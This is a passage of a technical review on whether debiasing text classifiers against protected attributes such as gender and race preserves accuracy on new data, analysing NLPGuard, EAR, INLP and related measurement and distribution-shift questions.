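# Does removing a text classifier's reliance on protected attributes preserve its accuracy on new data?

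## What is being asked, and how it is measured

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of writing to one of a fixed set of categories. It might label a film review "positive" or "negative", a comment "toxic" or "not toxic", or a short biography with an occupation. Developers train a model on many correctly labelled texts, adjusting it until its predictions match the labels. This procedure does not separate features that are relevant to the task from features that only correlate with the labels. If the labels correlate with the sex, race or religion of the people who wrote the texts or who appear in them, cues to those characteristics help the model match the labels, so it tends to learn them.

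Protected attributes are personal characteristics, such as sex, race and religion, that law or policy forbids using as a basis for decisions. A classifier relies on a protected attribute to the degree that cues to the attribute change its predictions. Researchers have proposed many methods for removing this reliance, and they often report that doing so preserves accuracy. Whether accuracy also holds on new data depends on how that data differs from the old data and on what the method removed.

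### How a classifier comes to use gender or race

De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Bias in Bios*, collected 397,340 English-language biographies from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They searched for lines that open with a name followed by "is a" and an occupation, kept the 28 most frequent occupations, and cut off that opening sentence, so that a classifier has to work out the occupation from the rest. The median biography is 72 words or word pieces long. People usually write such texts in the third person, which let the researchers infer gender from the pronouns. The resulting variable is binary, a simplification they acknowledge. They set aside 65% of the biographies for training, 10% for tuning and 25% for testing, with each occupation in the same proportion throughout. (Later copies of the dataset are slightly smaller, because some of the web pages have vanished.)

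The occupations vary widely in size, with 118,400 professors but only 1,406 rappers. They also vary in gender balance. *Debiasing Embeddings for Reduced Gender Bias in Text Classification* (Prost, Thain and Bolukbasi, 2019) reports counts by gender for the same data, but its table swaps the headings for women and men, which is corrected here. Physicians are split almost equally, while there are 17,263 women and 1,738 men among nurses, and 2,023 women and 11,637 men among surgeons.

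A biography that mentions years of experience in weight-loss surgery and patient support could describe a nurse or a surgeon. Among women in the dataset with one of these two occupations, nurses outnumber surgeons by more than eight to one, while among men surgeons outnumber nurses by nearly seven to one. The word "she" therefore carries a lot of information about the label, and a classifier that did not use it would make more mistakes on the training data.

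In sentiment classification, the cue can be the writer's dialect. Shen, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Does Representational Fairness Imply Empirical Fairness?*, trained classifiers to tell happy tweets from sad ones in African American English and Standard American English, with dialect as a stand-in for the writer's ethnicity. Their training set is 40% happy tweets in African American English, 10% happy in Standard, 10% sad in African American and 40% sad in Standard. Each dialect makes up half the data, as does each sentiment, but a program that labelled every African American English tweet "happy" and every other tweet "sad" would still be right 80% of the time without considering the mood of the text. The experimenters introduced this skew deliberately, whereas the skew in the biographies comes from the labour market.

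A skew in the data does not prove that a given model exploits it. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) illustrates this with a dataset of sentence pairs in which the word "never" is associated with the label "contradiction" at an odds ratio of 2.86. To test whether a model depends on such a cue, the study uses a language model to edit the cue out while keeping the meaning, then checks whether the prediction changes. BERT, a widely used language model, depended on nine of ten candidate cues, while RoBERTa, a close relative trained on the same data, depended on six. On a sentiment task, the procedure found no exploited cues, and debiasing against the candidates did not help. When a report finds that accuracy held up after debiasing, the reason may therefore be that the model relied little on the cues to begin with.

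### Three aims that papers often merge

"Removing reliance" can mean that the model does not use the attribute, that its internal representation does not encode it, or that its error rates are equal across groups. A method can achieve one of these without achieving the others.

Non-use is the aim of "fairness through unawareness", a standard that an algorithm meets if protected attributes play no explicit part in its decisions. *NLPGuard* (Greco, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) adopts this standard when it deletes protected words from training data. Non-encoding concerns the representation, the list of numbers into which a model converts a text before its last layer picks a label. *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (Elazar and Goldberg, 2018) seeks representations that don't encode the attribute, so that no subsequent step can use it. Later concept erasure methods have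 the same aim. Equal error rates are a property of outcomes. They require, for example, that the classifier recognise real surgeons equally often whether they are men or women.

If a representation contains no information about gender, a final layer that receives only that representation cannot use gender. But a model can also encode gender and give it no weight. Even a classifier that doesn't use gender can have different error rates for men and women. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that men and women in the same occupation may describe themselves differently or specialise in different things. If male nurses wrote less about patient care, for example, a classifier that uses only words about patient care would miss more of them, even if all pronouns had been removed from its input.

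A classifier can also have equal error rates across groups while openly using the protected attribute. Shen and colleagues tested a method called Gate, which uses the author's group directly in its predictions and balances the training data so that the model does not learn the skew. An outside classifier could identify the group from Gate's representation every time. Yet Gate scored 90.1 on the tweets, on a scale where 100 means equal recognition rates, against 61.2 for ordinary training, which only minimises average error. By contrast, the two methods that hid gender best on the biographies scored 84.3 and 85.2, no real improvement on the 85.1 of ordinary training.

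Across all their methods, the correlation between hiding the attribute and equalising the rates was 0.07 on tweets and −0.22 on biographies. Those coefficients rest on only five families of methods, so I would not read them as a general law; the individual counterexamples are stronger evidence. *On the Independence of Association Bias and Empirical Fairness in Language Models* (Cabello, Jørgensen and Søgaard, 2023) similarly concludes that stereotyped associations inside a model and unequal performance across groups can be independent. By contrast, *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters* (2022) reports that how easily gender can be extracted, measured by how far a representation compresses the gender labels, correlates with bias in outcomes. It also reports that some methods shrink the outcome gaps but leave the underlying language model as biased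 as before. Ease of extraction may well be a useful warning sign, but the outcomes still have to be measured directly.

### Measuring reliance, leakage and gaps

The most direct way to test whether a classifier uses a protected attribute is to change the attribute and leave the rest of the text alone. De-Arteaga and colleagues removed first names from the test biographies and swapped the pronouns and titles for those of the other gender. Between 4.6% and 12.2% of predictions changed, depending on the type of classifier. Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, use a stricter measure of accuracy that counts an example as correct only if the classifier gets it right for every value of the attribute. When they varied the identity terms in comments, a toxicity classifier with 90.1% ordinary accuracy scored 74.9% on this measure.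 A classifier that ignores those terms would score the same on both. Swapping doesn't test for reliance on clues that the experimenter leaves unchanged. For example, a biography with "she" changed to "he" may still mention a women's college. The method also assumes that the correct label stays the same, which is safe for occupations but less safe for toxicity, because changing an identity term can change whether a comment is an insult.

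A cruder check is to rank the words that contribute most to a model's predictions and count how many name a protected attribute. Greco and colleagues found 93 among the top 400 for one toxicity classifier. This count gives little information about how often those words occur or how many predictions they decide, and it can miss words that hint at a group without naming it. A fall from 93 to 40 therefore does not mean that the model's reliance on the attribute has fallen by more than half.

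Leakage is how accurately a separate classifier, often called a probe or an attacker, can predict the attribute from the model's representation. For two groups of equal size, 50% is chance. The attacker must have taken no part in training the model, because the model learns to defeat the adversary it trains against. Elazar and Goldberg criticise earlier work for reporting only that adversary's accuracy. Even with a new attacker, the measured leakage is a lower bound, because a stronger attacker might recover more.

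Leakage can also overstate how much a classifier relies on gender. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that a probe for gender may put weight on task features that correlate with gender, even when the gender features alone would give it a perfect score. In the biographies, going by the counts of Prost and colleagues, someone who knew only a person's occupation could guess the gender correctly about 63% of the time, against 54% for always guessing "man". A good occupation classifier should therefore show some leakage. De-Arteaga and colleagues avoided the problem by testing for gender on a sample with equal numbers of men and women in every occupation.

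The usual measure of whether error rates are equal is the true-positive-rate gap, which is the difference between two groups in the share of a class's true members that the classifier correctly identifies. One of De-Arteaga and colleagues' classifiers correctly identified 71% of male surgeons and 54.5% of female surgeons, a gap of 16.5 points. Women were 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data but only 11.6% of those the classifier correctly identified, so a recruiter who relied on it would see a smaller share of women among surgeons than there really is.

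Papers summarize the gaps for the 28 occupations differently. Prost and colleagues take the plain average, while Shen and colleagues take the root mean square, which gives more weight to large gaps. Both methods count rappers as much as professors, although the data include only 136 women rappers. A test set of one quarter would contain about 34 of them, so a single changed prediction would move their rate by about three percentage points. The gap also doesn't measure how many people are wrongly assigned to an occupation, and it can close because results get worse for the better-served group.

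### Measuring performance

Accuracy is the share of predictions that are correct, so it depends mostly on the common classes. On the biographies, a classifier that always answers "professor" is right 30% of the time, and misclassifying every rapper lowers accuracy by about a third of a percentage point.

Macro-F1 corrects for that by averaging the F1 scores of all classes with equal weight. A class's F1 score is the harmonic mean of its precision (the share of texts assigned to the class that belong there) and its recall (the share of texts belonging to the class that the classifier found). The choice of average can matter more than the effect of debiasing. The toxicity classifier of Greco and colleagues scores 0.82 on macro-F1 and 0.93 when classes are weighted by size, from the same predictions. Macro-F1 doesn't balance groups, though, so if gender predicts the label in the test data, using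 gender raises macro-F1 as it raises accuracy.

AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment gets a higher toxicity score than a randomly chosen harmless one. It doesn't require a cut-off between "toxic" and "not toxic", which makes models easier to compare but makes it harder to predict how they will perform in use. For example, if every score rises by the same amount on new text, the AUC stays the same but the old cut-off produces more false alarms.

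Worst-group accuracy is a classifier's accuracy on the group where it does worst, with each group defined by a label and a protected attribute, such as harmless comments that mention Muslims. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of datasets for testing models under changed conditions, uses this measure for some 448,000 online comments labelled for toxicity and for the demographic groups they mention. On that data, *Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization* (2021) found that ordinary training had the highest average accuracy of the methods compared but the lowest worst-group accuracy. The paper treats high worst-group accuracy as a sign that the model does not mistake mentions of identity for toxicity. That inference is reasonable, but a low score is harder to interpret because a model can also do badly on a group whose comments are few, ambiguous or mislabelled.

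### Four kinds of test

All of these numbers, for fairness as well as accuracy, depend on the test set. *Impossibility results for fair representations* (2021) proves that no representation can guarantee that every classifier built on it will give positive predictions to two groups at the same rate in every population.

An in-distribution test uses data from the same source as the training data, in the same proportions. *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models* (2023) defines this formally as training and test examples sampled from the same probability distribution. The standard test split of Bias in Bios is an in-distribution test. Any cue that worked in training works equally well on it, so the results can't show whether a classifier has learned what nurses do or only that nurses are women.

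In a correlation shift, the link between attribute and label is stronger or weaker in the test data than in the training data. For example, Shen and colleagues trained on the 40/10/10/40 mixture of tweets and tested on tweets in which all four combinations are equally common. Koh and colleagues call the broader case, where the test data contains the same groups as the training data but in different proportions, a "subpopulation shift".

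A domain shift changes the source or style of the text. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (2021) pairs film reviews with reviews of local businesses, where "positive" means the same thing but the vocabulary differs. In the simplest version, which *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022) calls covariate shift, the mix of texts changes but the correct label for each text stays the same.

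Task transfer of a method means applying the same debiasing procedure to a newly trained classifier for another task, as Greco and colleagues do when they move from toxicity to sentiment and occupations. The results show that the procedure is versatile, but no classifier is tested out of distribution, because each one's test data resembles its own training data.

Only correlation shift and domain shift test a classifier out of distribution, but the field's inconsistent terminology makes this easy to miss. The 2023 survey notes that researchers often use "domain shift" and "distribution shift" interchangeably, and *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) still lists correlation shift as a type of domain shift.

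Passing one of these two tests is weak evidence of passing the other. *OoD-Bench* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2021) compared ordinary training with fifteen methods designed for out-of-distribution data. Each of its image datasets was dominated either by correlation shift or by diversity shift, the paper's term for the appearance of features absent from training, which is close to domain shift. Most of the methods beat ordinary training on no more than one kind of shift, and only three of the fifteen ranked above it on the diversity-shift datasets.

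Some domain shifts also do not reduce performance. Koh and colleagues list several that they left out for this reason, including sentiment classification across product categories on Amazon and across users on Yelp. A debiased classifier's stable accuracy on such data is evidence that debiasing helped only if the original classifier did worse.

### Why the sign of the cost depends on the test set

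Suppose the task is to tell nurses from surgeons, with equal numbers of each and equal numbers of men and women. One classifier uses only gender, labeling every woman a nurse and every man a surgeon, so its accuracy is the share of people who are female nurses or male surgeons. Another ignores gender, uses the rest of the text, and is right 85% of the time whatever that share is.

| Test data | Gender agrees with label | Uses only gender | Ignores gender | Effect of ignoring gender |
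|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as training | 90% | 90% | 85% | −5 points |
| Break-even | 85% | 85% | 85% | 0 |
| Balanced | 50% | 50% | 85% | +35 points |
| Reversed | 10% | 10% | 85% | +75 points |

If the rate of agreement is *a*%, removing gender lowers accuracy by *a* − 85 points, so it reduces accuracy only when agreement exceeds 85%. For the same pair of classifiers, a researcher would therefore report a small loss when testing on data like the training data and a large gain when testing on balanced data. Ye and colleagues measure the size of a correlation shift on a scale from 0 to 1 by comparing the probability of each label, given the cue, in the training and test data. With gender as the cue, their formula gives 0.4 for the balanced test here and 0.8 for the reversed one.

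A classifier that can read the text may still reach its best training accuracy by using gender alone. Suppose gender is right in 90% of the training cases and the text in 85%, and the two cues err independently of each other. They then conflict in 22% of cases. Only gender is right in 13.5% of all cases (0.90 × 0.15), and only the text is right in 8.5% (0.10 × 0.85). Following gender in every conflict therefore gives the best training accuracy these two cues allow, and it produces the same predictions as using gender alone.

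*Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) introduced an image dataset of handwritten digits coloured red or green so that colour predicted the label better than shape did in the training data. According to *Fishr* (2021), colour agrees with the label 90% of the time in one part of the training data, 80% in the other, and 10% in the test data. A model that used only shape would be 75% accurate. A model trained in the ordinary way did well on the training data but worse than chance on the test data.

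Real classifiers combine many cues, which reduces the contrast but doesn't eliminate it. Khani and Liang placed two handwritten digits side by side, used the left one as the label, and made the right one match it 90% of the time. A model given both digits was right on 96.6% of the matching pairs and 53.4% of the others, compared with 94.8% and 64.1% for a model given only the left digit. Removing the right digit lowered overall accuracy from 92.7% to 92.1%.

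Those group figures also determine each model's accuracy on other mixtures, provided the pairs within each group stay the same, because overall accuracy is the average of the two figures weighted by the groups' shares. The models would be equally accurate if about 86% of pairs matched. If half matched, the model without the extra digit would be 79% accurate and the other 75%. If a tenth matched, the figures would be 67% and 58%. Neither model's overall accuracy can fall below its accuracy on its weaker group in any mixture.

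## Deleting protected words from the training data: NLPGuard

NLPGuard, the method of Greco and colleagues, removes words that name protected attributes from training data to stop a classifier from learning to rely on them. A developer supplies a trained classifier, its training data, and unlabelled text of the kind the classifier will be used on. NLPGuard produces an edited copy of the training data, and the developer trains a new classifier on that copy.

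NLPGuard aims for fairness through unawareness, which means not using protected attributes. With a table of loan applicants, a developer can drop the column headed "sex". Text has no such columns, so Greco and colleagues propose that words associated with protected characteristics should not influence the decision unless the task requires them. They take the characteristics from the UK's Equality Act 2010, which lists nine, including race, sex, disability, marriage and pregnancy.

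### Ranking, marking and editing the words

NLPGuard first looks for the words that most influence the classifier's predictions. It uses integrated gradients, a technique that starts from a blank input, moves in small steps towards the real text, and adds up how strongly the classifier's score responds to each word at each step. For toxicity, NLPGuard does this for every text that the classifier labels toxic. It then averages each word's scores over all its occurrences. Averaging lets rare words rank highly, as Greco and colleagues intended, but it also means that a word found in three comments can outrank one that changes the decision in thousands.

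The researchers kept the 400 highest-ranked words, about a tenth of the total, because deleting more words from the test comments barely lowered the classifier's F1 score further. SHAP, an alternative to integrated gradients that hides words in many combinations and records how the classifier's output changes, picked 307 of the same 400, so nearly a quarter of the list depends on the choice of technique. SHAP took about 30 seconds per text, compared with 0.2 seconds for integrated gradients.

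A language model, GPT-3.5-Turbo, then receives each word on its own, with definitions of the nine characteristics. It assigns the word to one of them or to none, and adds a reliability score and a short explanation. It can also catch words that refer to a group only indirectly, such as "headscarf", which it assigned to religion. Of the toxicity classifier's 400 words, GPT-3.5-Turbo marked 93 as protected, two experts from the research team marked 72 and 66, and crowd workers marked 108. A fixed dictionary of 51 terms from earlier research matched only 9, which is a good reason to build the list from the classifier's own vocabulary.

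The experts agreed closely with each other. Their Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.81, where 1 is complete agreement. Kappa between GPT-3.5-Turbo and the experts was 0.67 and 0.56, and between the crowd workers and the experts it was 0.48 and 0.44. The paper's headline figure is that 23% of the most predictive words name protected attributes, but it would be 17% or 18% by the experts' count. GPT-3.5-Turbo also counts these words after retraining, and it may overcount by a different proportion then.

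The last step edits the training data, and Greco and colleagues tried five ways of doing it:

- Sentence removal deletes every training text that contains a marked word.
- Word removal deletes the word and keeps the rest of the text.
- Synonym replacement swaps the word for one of its five nearest neighbours in GloVe, a set of word vectors that places words with similar uses close together.
- Synonym expansion adds new versions of the text, one for each of those five neighbours.
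- Hypernym replacement substitutes a more general term from the lexical database WordNet, as "animal" would replace "dog".

The new classifier starts from the original BERT weights and trains only on the edited data. The texts it later classifies are unedited and can still contain protected words. BERT's earlier training on general text also included those words, and none of the five edits changes what it learned there.

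### Toxicity in Wikipedia comments

The main experiment starts from a public toxicity classifier in the Detoxify library, a BERT model trained on 159,571 Wikipedia comments. The test is in-distribution because its 153,164 comments come from the same source. About 64,000 of them (42%) have toxicity labels.

| Edit to the training data | Change in number of comments | Macro-F1 | Weighted F1 | AUC | Protected words in top 400 | Of these, also on the original list |
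|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original classifier) | – | 0.815 | 0.926 | 0.986 | 93 | – |
| Sentence removal | −6,000 | 0.816 | 0.934 | 0.981 | 37 | 16 |
| Word removal | 0 | 0.828 | 0.938 | 0.981 | 40 | 21 |
| Synonym replacement | 0 | 0.812 | 0.926 | 0.983 | 56 | 36 |
| Synonym expansion | +108,000 | 0.783 | 0.908 | 0.981 | 80 | 50 |
| Hypernym replacement | 0 | 0.812 | 0.927 | 0.983 | 51 | 32 |

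Both kinds of removal cut the count of protected words by more than half. Replacement works less well, and Greco and colleagues suggest that this is perhaps because it brings in new protected words. The nearest neighbours of a word for one religion, for example, are likely to include words for others. But even after removal, about half the protected words in the top 400 were not on the original list. The ranking always has 400 places, so when strong words drop out, weaker ones move up, and some of those name groups too. We can't tell from the count whether the new classifier has picked up new cues or whether weak old ones have just moved up the ranking.

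Macro-F1 rose by 0.001 with sentence removal and by 0.013 with word removal, while AUC fell by 0.005 with both. F1 was measured only on the label "toxic", at one cut-off, while AUC was averaged over six labels. One of the six is "identity attack", where the mention of a group is part of what the classifier has to detect. Deleting group names could plausibly lower the AUC for that label most, but the paper doesn't report AUC for each label.

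The cut-off may also explain part of the rise in F1. Greco and colleagues observed that the removal strategies reduced false alarms. Giving every comment a somewhat lower score would also reduce false alarms, and could raise F1 even if the classifier had become slightly worse at ranking comments. In that case, a stricter cut-off for the original classifier would have produced some of the same gain without any debiasing.

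These differences are small, and the paper reports no repeated runs or error bars. The later experiment on company reviews provides a rough check, because it applied the same two strategies to the same training data with a different word list and scored the results on the same Wikipedia test set. Sentence removal reached a macro-F1 of 0.824 there, against 0.816 here. That difference of 0.008 may come from the word list or from chance, but it is eight times the gain over the original classifier. The comparison with the original classifier also lacks a control. That classifier came ready-made from Detoxify, whereas Greco and colleagues trained the others themselves, and they report no classifier trained with their own settings on the unedited data. The results support the claim that F1 held up under removal, but they don't establish that debiasing improved it. The paper's introduction claims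 a 0.8% gain in accuracy, which matches the rise in weighted F1 under sentence removal, but macro-F1 hardly moved under that strategy.

Another reason for the stability is that the deleted words are rare. Sentence removal took out about 6,000 comments, less than 4% of the training data. If the words are equally rare in the test set, some 96% of the test comments contain none of them, and the overall scores mostly reflect how the classifier handles those comments. A moderator would want to know how it handles the comments that do contain the words.

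On that point, the paper gives four example sentences. The original classifier gave a toxicity probability of 0.53 to a sentence that praises a city and mentions its black residents, 0.62 to one in favour of a bill on homosexual marriage, and 0.88 to one that calls a city modern because nobody judges gay people there. After retraining, these probabilities fell to 0.00, 0.00 and 0.16, while the probability for the fourth sentence, which is abusive, fell only from 0.99 to 0.98. The examples show that the method can work, but measuring how often it does would require a score for each group, such as worst-group accuracy, on comments that the researchers had not picked as illustrations.

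### Company reviews: reliance without accuracy

Greco and colleagues next ran the Wikipedia classifier on 439,163 reviews of American companies, which current and former employees posted on an online platform between 2008 and 2020. These reviews differ from the classifier's training text in source and style, so this is a domain shift. The classifier flagged 7,224 reviews, or 1.6%, as toxic. Among the 400 words that contributed most to those decisions, GPT-3.5-Turbo marked 76 as protected.

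The researchers then removed either the 76 words or the comments containing them from the Wikipedia training data, and retrained a classifier on each version. On the reviews, the number of protected words in the top 400 fell by 79% to 16 with the comments removed, and by 75% to 19 with only the words removed.

Beside these counts, the paper reports macro-F1 scores of 0.824 and 0.825, against 0.815 for the original classifier, and AUCs of 0.979 and 0.983, against 0.986. According to the caption, these scores come from the Wikipedia test set, though a reader could easily take them for scores on the reviews. The original classifier's scores are also identical to those in the first experiment. Accuracy on the reviews could not be measured because they had no toxicity labels, but NLPGuard can measure reliance from the classifier's predictions alone. The experiment therefore measured reliance out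 of distribution and accuracy only in distribution.

The abstract obscures this by reporting a reduction in reliance of up to 79% "while slightly improving accuracy". For toxicity, the 79% was measured on the reviews and the improvement on Wikipedia. The experiment doesn't show whether the new classifiers are more or less accurate on company reviews than the old one. They could well be more accurate. An employee who complains that managers never promote women, or that colleagues mock someone's religion, names a protected group without being toxic, and the original classifier may have flagged many such complaints. But the new classifiers could also miss abuse that the old one caught.

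The paper doesn't even report how many reviews the new classifiers flagged. That number would also help in interpreting the fall from 76 to 16, because NLPGuard ranks words only over the texts that a classifier itself labels toxic, so the "before" and "after" lists may come from quite different sets of reviews. Hand-labelling a few hundred flagged reviews would have shown how many were false alarms. Estimating how much abuse each classifier missed would take far more labelling, since toxic reviews are rare on a moderated platform.

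### Sentiment

For the sentiment experiment, Greco and colleagues trained a new BERT classifier to label texts as negative, neutral or positive. They trained it on about 160,000 tweets and Reddit comments about India's 2019 general election and tested it on 40,000 more from the same collection. The experiment therefore tests whether the method works on another task, but not whether the classifier stays accurate on out-of-distribution data.

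There were fewer protected words to remove than in the toxicity classifier. Of the 200 words that contributed most to negative predictions, 16 were protected, as were 11 of the 200 that contributed most to positive predictions. Sentence removal deleted about 5,000 negative and 8,000 positive training texts and reduced the counts to 8 and 5. Word removal left the counts unchanged. Only 2 of the original protected words remained on each list, but 14 new ones appeared among the negative words and 9 among the positive.

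The way the researchers made these edits may have contributed. They edited each class separately, deleting protected words on the negative list only from the negative training texts. Because those words stayed in the neutral and positive texts, a classifier trained on that data could learn to treat them as evidence that a text is not negative. This can replace one association between a group and a label with the opposite one. Deleting the words from all three classes would avoid the problem.

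F1 was 0.96 for all three classifiers, though rounding to two decimal places could hide a difference of almost 0.01. The result fits the simplest explanation, that a classifier loses little when protected words are deleted if it made little use of them.

### Occupations, and two rival methods

The second task transfer uses a version of De-Arteaga and colleagues' biographies with 393,423 texts and no first names. Greco and colleagues trained a separate yes-or-no classifier for each of five common occupations, instead of one classifier for all 28. They left the professor classifier out of the results because it relied on no gender words. For the other four, they compared word removal with two methods that change the model rather than the data. These are INLP, which repeatedly finds the direction in a representation that best predicts gender and projects it out, and entropy-based attention regularisation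 (EAR).

Attanasio, Nozza and colleagues (2022), in *Entropy-based Attention Regularization Frees Unintended Bias Mitigation from Lists*, proposed EAR as a way to reduce bias without any list of protected words. BERT builds its representation of each word by taking in information from all the words in the text, in proportions called attention weights, which add up to 1. If *a*ᵢⱼ is the weight that word *i* gives to word *j*, averaged over the parallel attention units of a layer and normalised, the entropy of word *i* is

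*H*ᵢ = −Σⱼ *a*ᵢⱼ log *a*ᵢⱼ

Entropy is high when the weights are spread out and low when they concentrate on a few words. Equal weights on four words give an entropy of 1.39, while putting 97% on one word and 1% on each of the others gives 0.17. Attanasio and colleagues found that words with low entropy tend to be ones a hate-speech classifier has overfitted to, such as slurs that occur almost only in hateful training texts. For each layer, EAR averages the entropy over all the words in a text. It then adds up these averages, multiplies the sum by a constant α, and subtracts the result from the ordinary training loss. This encourages the model to draw on a wider context for every word, whether or not the word names a group.

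The evidence for EAR in its original setting is mixed. Attanasio and colleagues tested it on three hate-speech datasets, using ordinary test data and artificial sentences that put each identity term into hateful and harmless templates equally often. The terms no longer predict the label in these sentences, so the second test involves a correlation shift. On English tweets about women, EAR raised the average AUC within each identity term from 71.0 to 80.1, and weighted F1 on ordinary test data from 69.6 to 70.9 (both on a scale of 100). On Italian tweets, the corresponding AUC rose only from 47.3 to 48.6, both below chance.

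The third dataset shows the largest gain in weighted F1 on ordinary test data, from 64.7 to 83.1. But 88% of that test set is hateful, so a classifier that labelled everything hateful would also score about 83. On the artificial sentences, weighted F1 fell from 50.2 to 40.1, closer to the 33.3 that such a classifier would score there, even though the AUC rose. Of the three results, only the English one clearly shows less bias with no loss of performance.

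In the occupation experiment, the three methods gave the following macro-F1 scores. The number of gender words among the 400 most important words is in brackets.

| Occupation | Original classifier | NLPGuard (word removal) | EAR | INLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 0.939 (11) | 0.932 (2) | 0.932 (4) | 0.762 (2) |
| Attorney | 0.943 (2) | 0.942 (0) | 0.940 (0) | 0.702 (1) |
| Journalist | 0.886 (3) | 0.887 (2) | 0.886 (1) | 0.528 (1) |
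| Physician | 0.936 (2) | 0.939 (0) | 0.941 (1) | 0.823 (0) |

NLPGuard and EAR hardly changed the F1 scores. The largest loss for either was 0.007, for nurses, the occupation in which gender is most informative and on which the original classifier used the most gender words. F1 rose slightly for physicians, who are split almost evenly between men and women. One would expect this pattern on in-distribution data, though one can't tell from single runs whether differences this small are real. Attanasio and colleagues trained some of their classifiers ten times from different random starting points and found a standard deviation of 13% for EAR and 37% for a rival method that uses a word list. Their datasets had only about 5,000 training texts, so results on 255,710 biographies should vary much less, but Greco and colleagues don't report how much their results vary.

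The counts of gender words are too small to rank the methods. Greco and colleagues report an average reduction of 79% for NLPGuard. That average includes a 100% reduction for the attorney classifier, which went from two gender words to none. For the journalist classifier, EAR and INLP each left one gender word and NLPGuard left two.

Counting all nine characteristics gives larger numbers and a somewhat clearer advantage for NLPGuard. After retraining on data without any of the marked words, the number of important protected words fell from 43 to 27 for the nurse classifier, from 18 to 8 for attorneys, from 32 to 18 for journalists, and from 24 to 16 for physicians. EAR matched this for nurses but left 11 for attorneys and 21 for journalists, and for physicians the number rose to 28. F1 again stayed within 0.01 of the original. EAR cannot target protected words specifically, so it isn't surprising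 that some remain important.

The INLP column looks like strong evidence that erasing gender from a representation hurts performance. Greco and colleagues write that the INLP models lost 10% on average and take this as an example of a method that achieves fairness by making the better-off group worse off. Their table shows a much larger loss. The four drops are 17.7, 24.1, 35.8 and 11.3 points. The average drop is 22.2 points, or 24% of the original score. Even the smallest drop exceeds 10% by either measure, so no average of these four rows could be 10%. Including the omitted professor classifier would not explain the difference, because its F1 would have had to rise by 39 points. The accepted manuscript in the Politecnico di Torino repository contains the same rows and the same 10%.

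The 22 points cannot be attributed to INLP either. For NLPGuard and EAR, the researchers fine-tuned the whole of BERT on the occupation task. For INLP, they froze BERT after its general training, applied the projection to the single vector it produces for each text, and trained only a final layer on top, as the original INLP paper did. But a frozen, general-purpose BERT will usually classify biographies less well than a fine-tuned one, even with all its gender information intact. To isolate the effect of erasure on accuracy, they would have needed a frozen BERT with the same final layer and no projection, which the paper does not report.

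The pattern of the losses also suggests that gender is not the main cause. INLP's largest loss is for journalists, where the original classifier had only 3 gender words in its top 400. Its loss for nurses, where the original classifier had 11, is half as large. The journalist score of 0.528 is barely above the just under 0.5 that a classifier would get by never answering "journalist", and losing gender alone seems unlikely to do that much damage.

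The paper doesn't report results for men and women separately under any method, so we can't tell whether NLPGuard made the better-off group worse off, or whether it made the classifiers recognise male nurses or female surgeons any more reliably. The dataset includes a gender label for every biography, so calculating the true-positive-rate gaps between men and women would have taken little extra work.

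### Words without their context

Of the limits that Greco and colleagues acknowledge, the main one for accuracy is that NLPGuard treats a word the same way wherever it occurs. If GPT-3.5-Turbo marks "black" as a word for race, the edit also applies to a comment about buying a black desk. Word removal garbles that harmless comment, and sentence removal discards it, along with other harmless comments that could have trained the classifier not to treat "black" as a sign of toxicity. In a small trial, the researchers gave GPT-3.5-Turbo up to ten example sentences for each word. Its judgements overlapped by 75% with those it had made without context, and some contradicted them.

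Sentence removal would delete every biography containing "he" or "she", which is most of them, and leave very little to train on. This is partly why the occupation experiment used word removal, although that strategy had failed to lower the number of protected words in the sentiment experiment.

The method also has the weaknesses of the technique that ranks the words. If integrated gradients miss a word, NLPGuard neither removes it nor counts it afterwards, so the same error affects both the removal and the evaluation. *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (2025), a paper on hate-speech detection, notes that recent research has challenged the assumption that such word scores can reliably detect and reduce bias. It adds that attempts to reduce the influence of sensitive features sometimes harm both performance and fairness. Neither point comes from a test of NLPGuard, but both are reasons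 to check its results with a different measure. Swapping the group named in a test comment and counting changed predictions would be an obvious choice, since it doesn't depend on word scores.

Leaving words off a list of protected words can greatly reduce a classifier's accuracy. When Attanasio and colleagues removed "woman" and "women" from the 24-word list of the rival method they tested on English tweets, its AUC on the artificial sentences fell from 78.1 to 68.6, below the 71.0 of a classifier with no debiasing. NLPGuard should be less prone to this problem because its automatic lists are much longer than the fixed dictionary that matched only 9 words, but nobody has measured the difference.

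NLPGuard's documentation describes a public software library with the same three components, so other researchers could run these checks. No one appears to have published an independent replication, or any test of an NLPGuard classifier on labelled text from a new source.

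## Removing identity terms from toxicity classifiers: why accuracy can fall

Khani and Liang removed identity terms (words that name a group, such as "gay" and "black") from comments in the Wikipedia collection that Greco and colleagues used to test NLPGuard. Accuracy on test comments from the same source fell by about one percentage point. The loss is small but seems odd at first, because a toxicity classifier shouldn't need to know which group a comment is about.

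Removing an attribute can lower accuracy for three reasons. First, the remaining features may not contain enough information to predict the label. If annotators called a comment toxic because of the group it names, even the best possible classifier does worse without the term. Second, removal may damage useful features. A method that makes religion unpredictable from a representation also has to remove task information correlated with religion. Third, removal can change how a model handles cases that its training data don't settle.

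Khani and Liang identified this last effect and isolated it in a theoretical setting where the other two reasons cannot apply. In this setting, the remaining features determine the correct answer exactly, and removing the attribute does not change them. The attribute is itself a function of those features, so it adds no information, but removing it can still make predictions worse.

### How a model fills in a feature it has never seen

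Suppose a model has to predict a number *y* from two features, *z*₁ and *z*₂. The correct rule is *y* = 2*z*₁ + 2*z*₂, so the true weights are [2, 2]. The attribute is *s* = *z*₁ + α*z*₂, with weights [1, α]. The only training example has *z*₁ = 1 and *z*₂ = 0, so *s* = 1 and *y* = 2. Because *z*₂ is 0, the example gives no information about how *z*₂ affects *y*.

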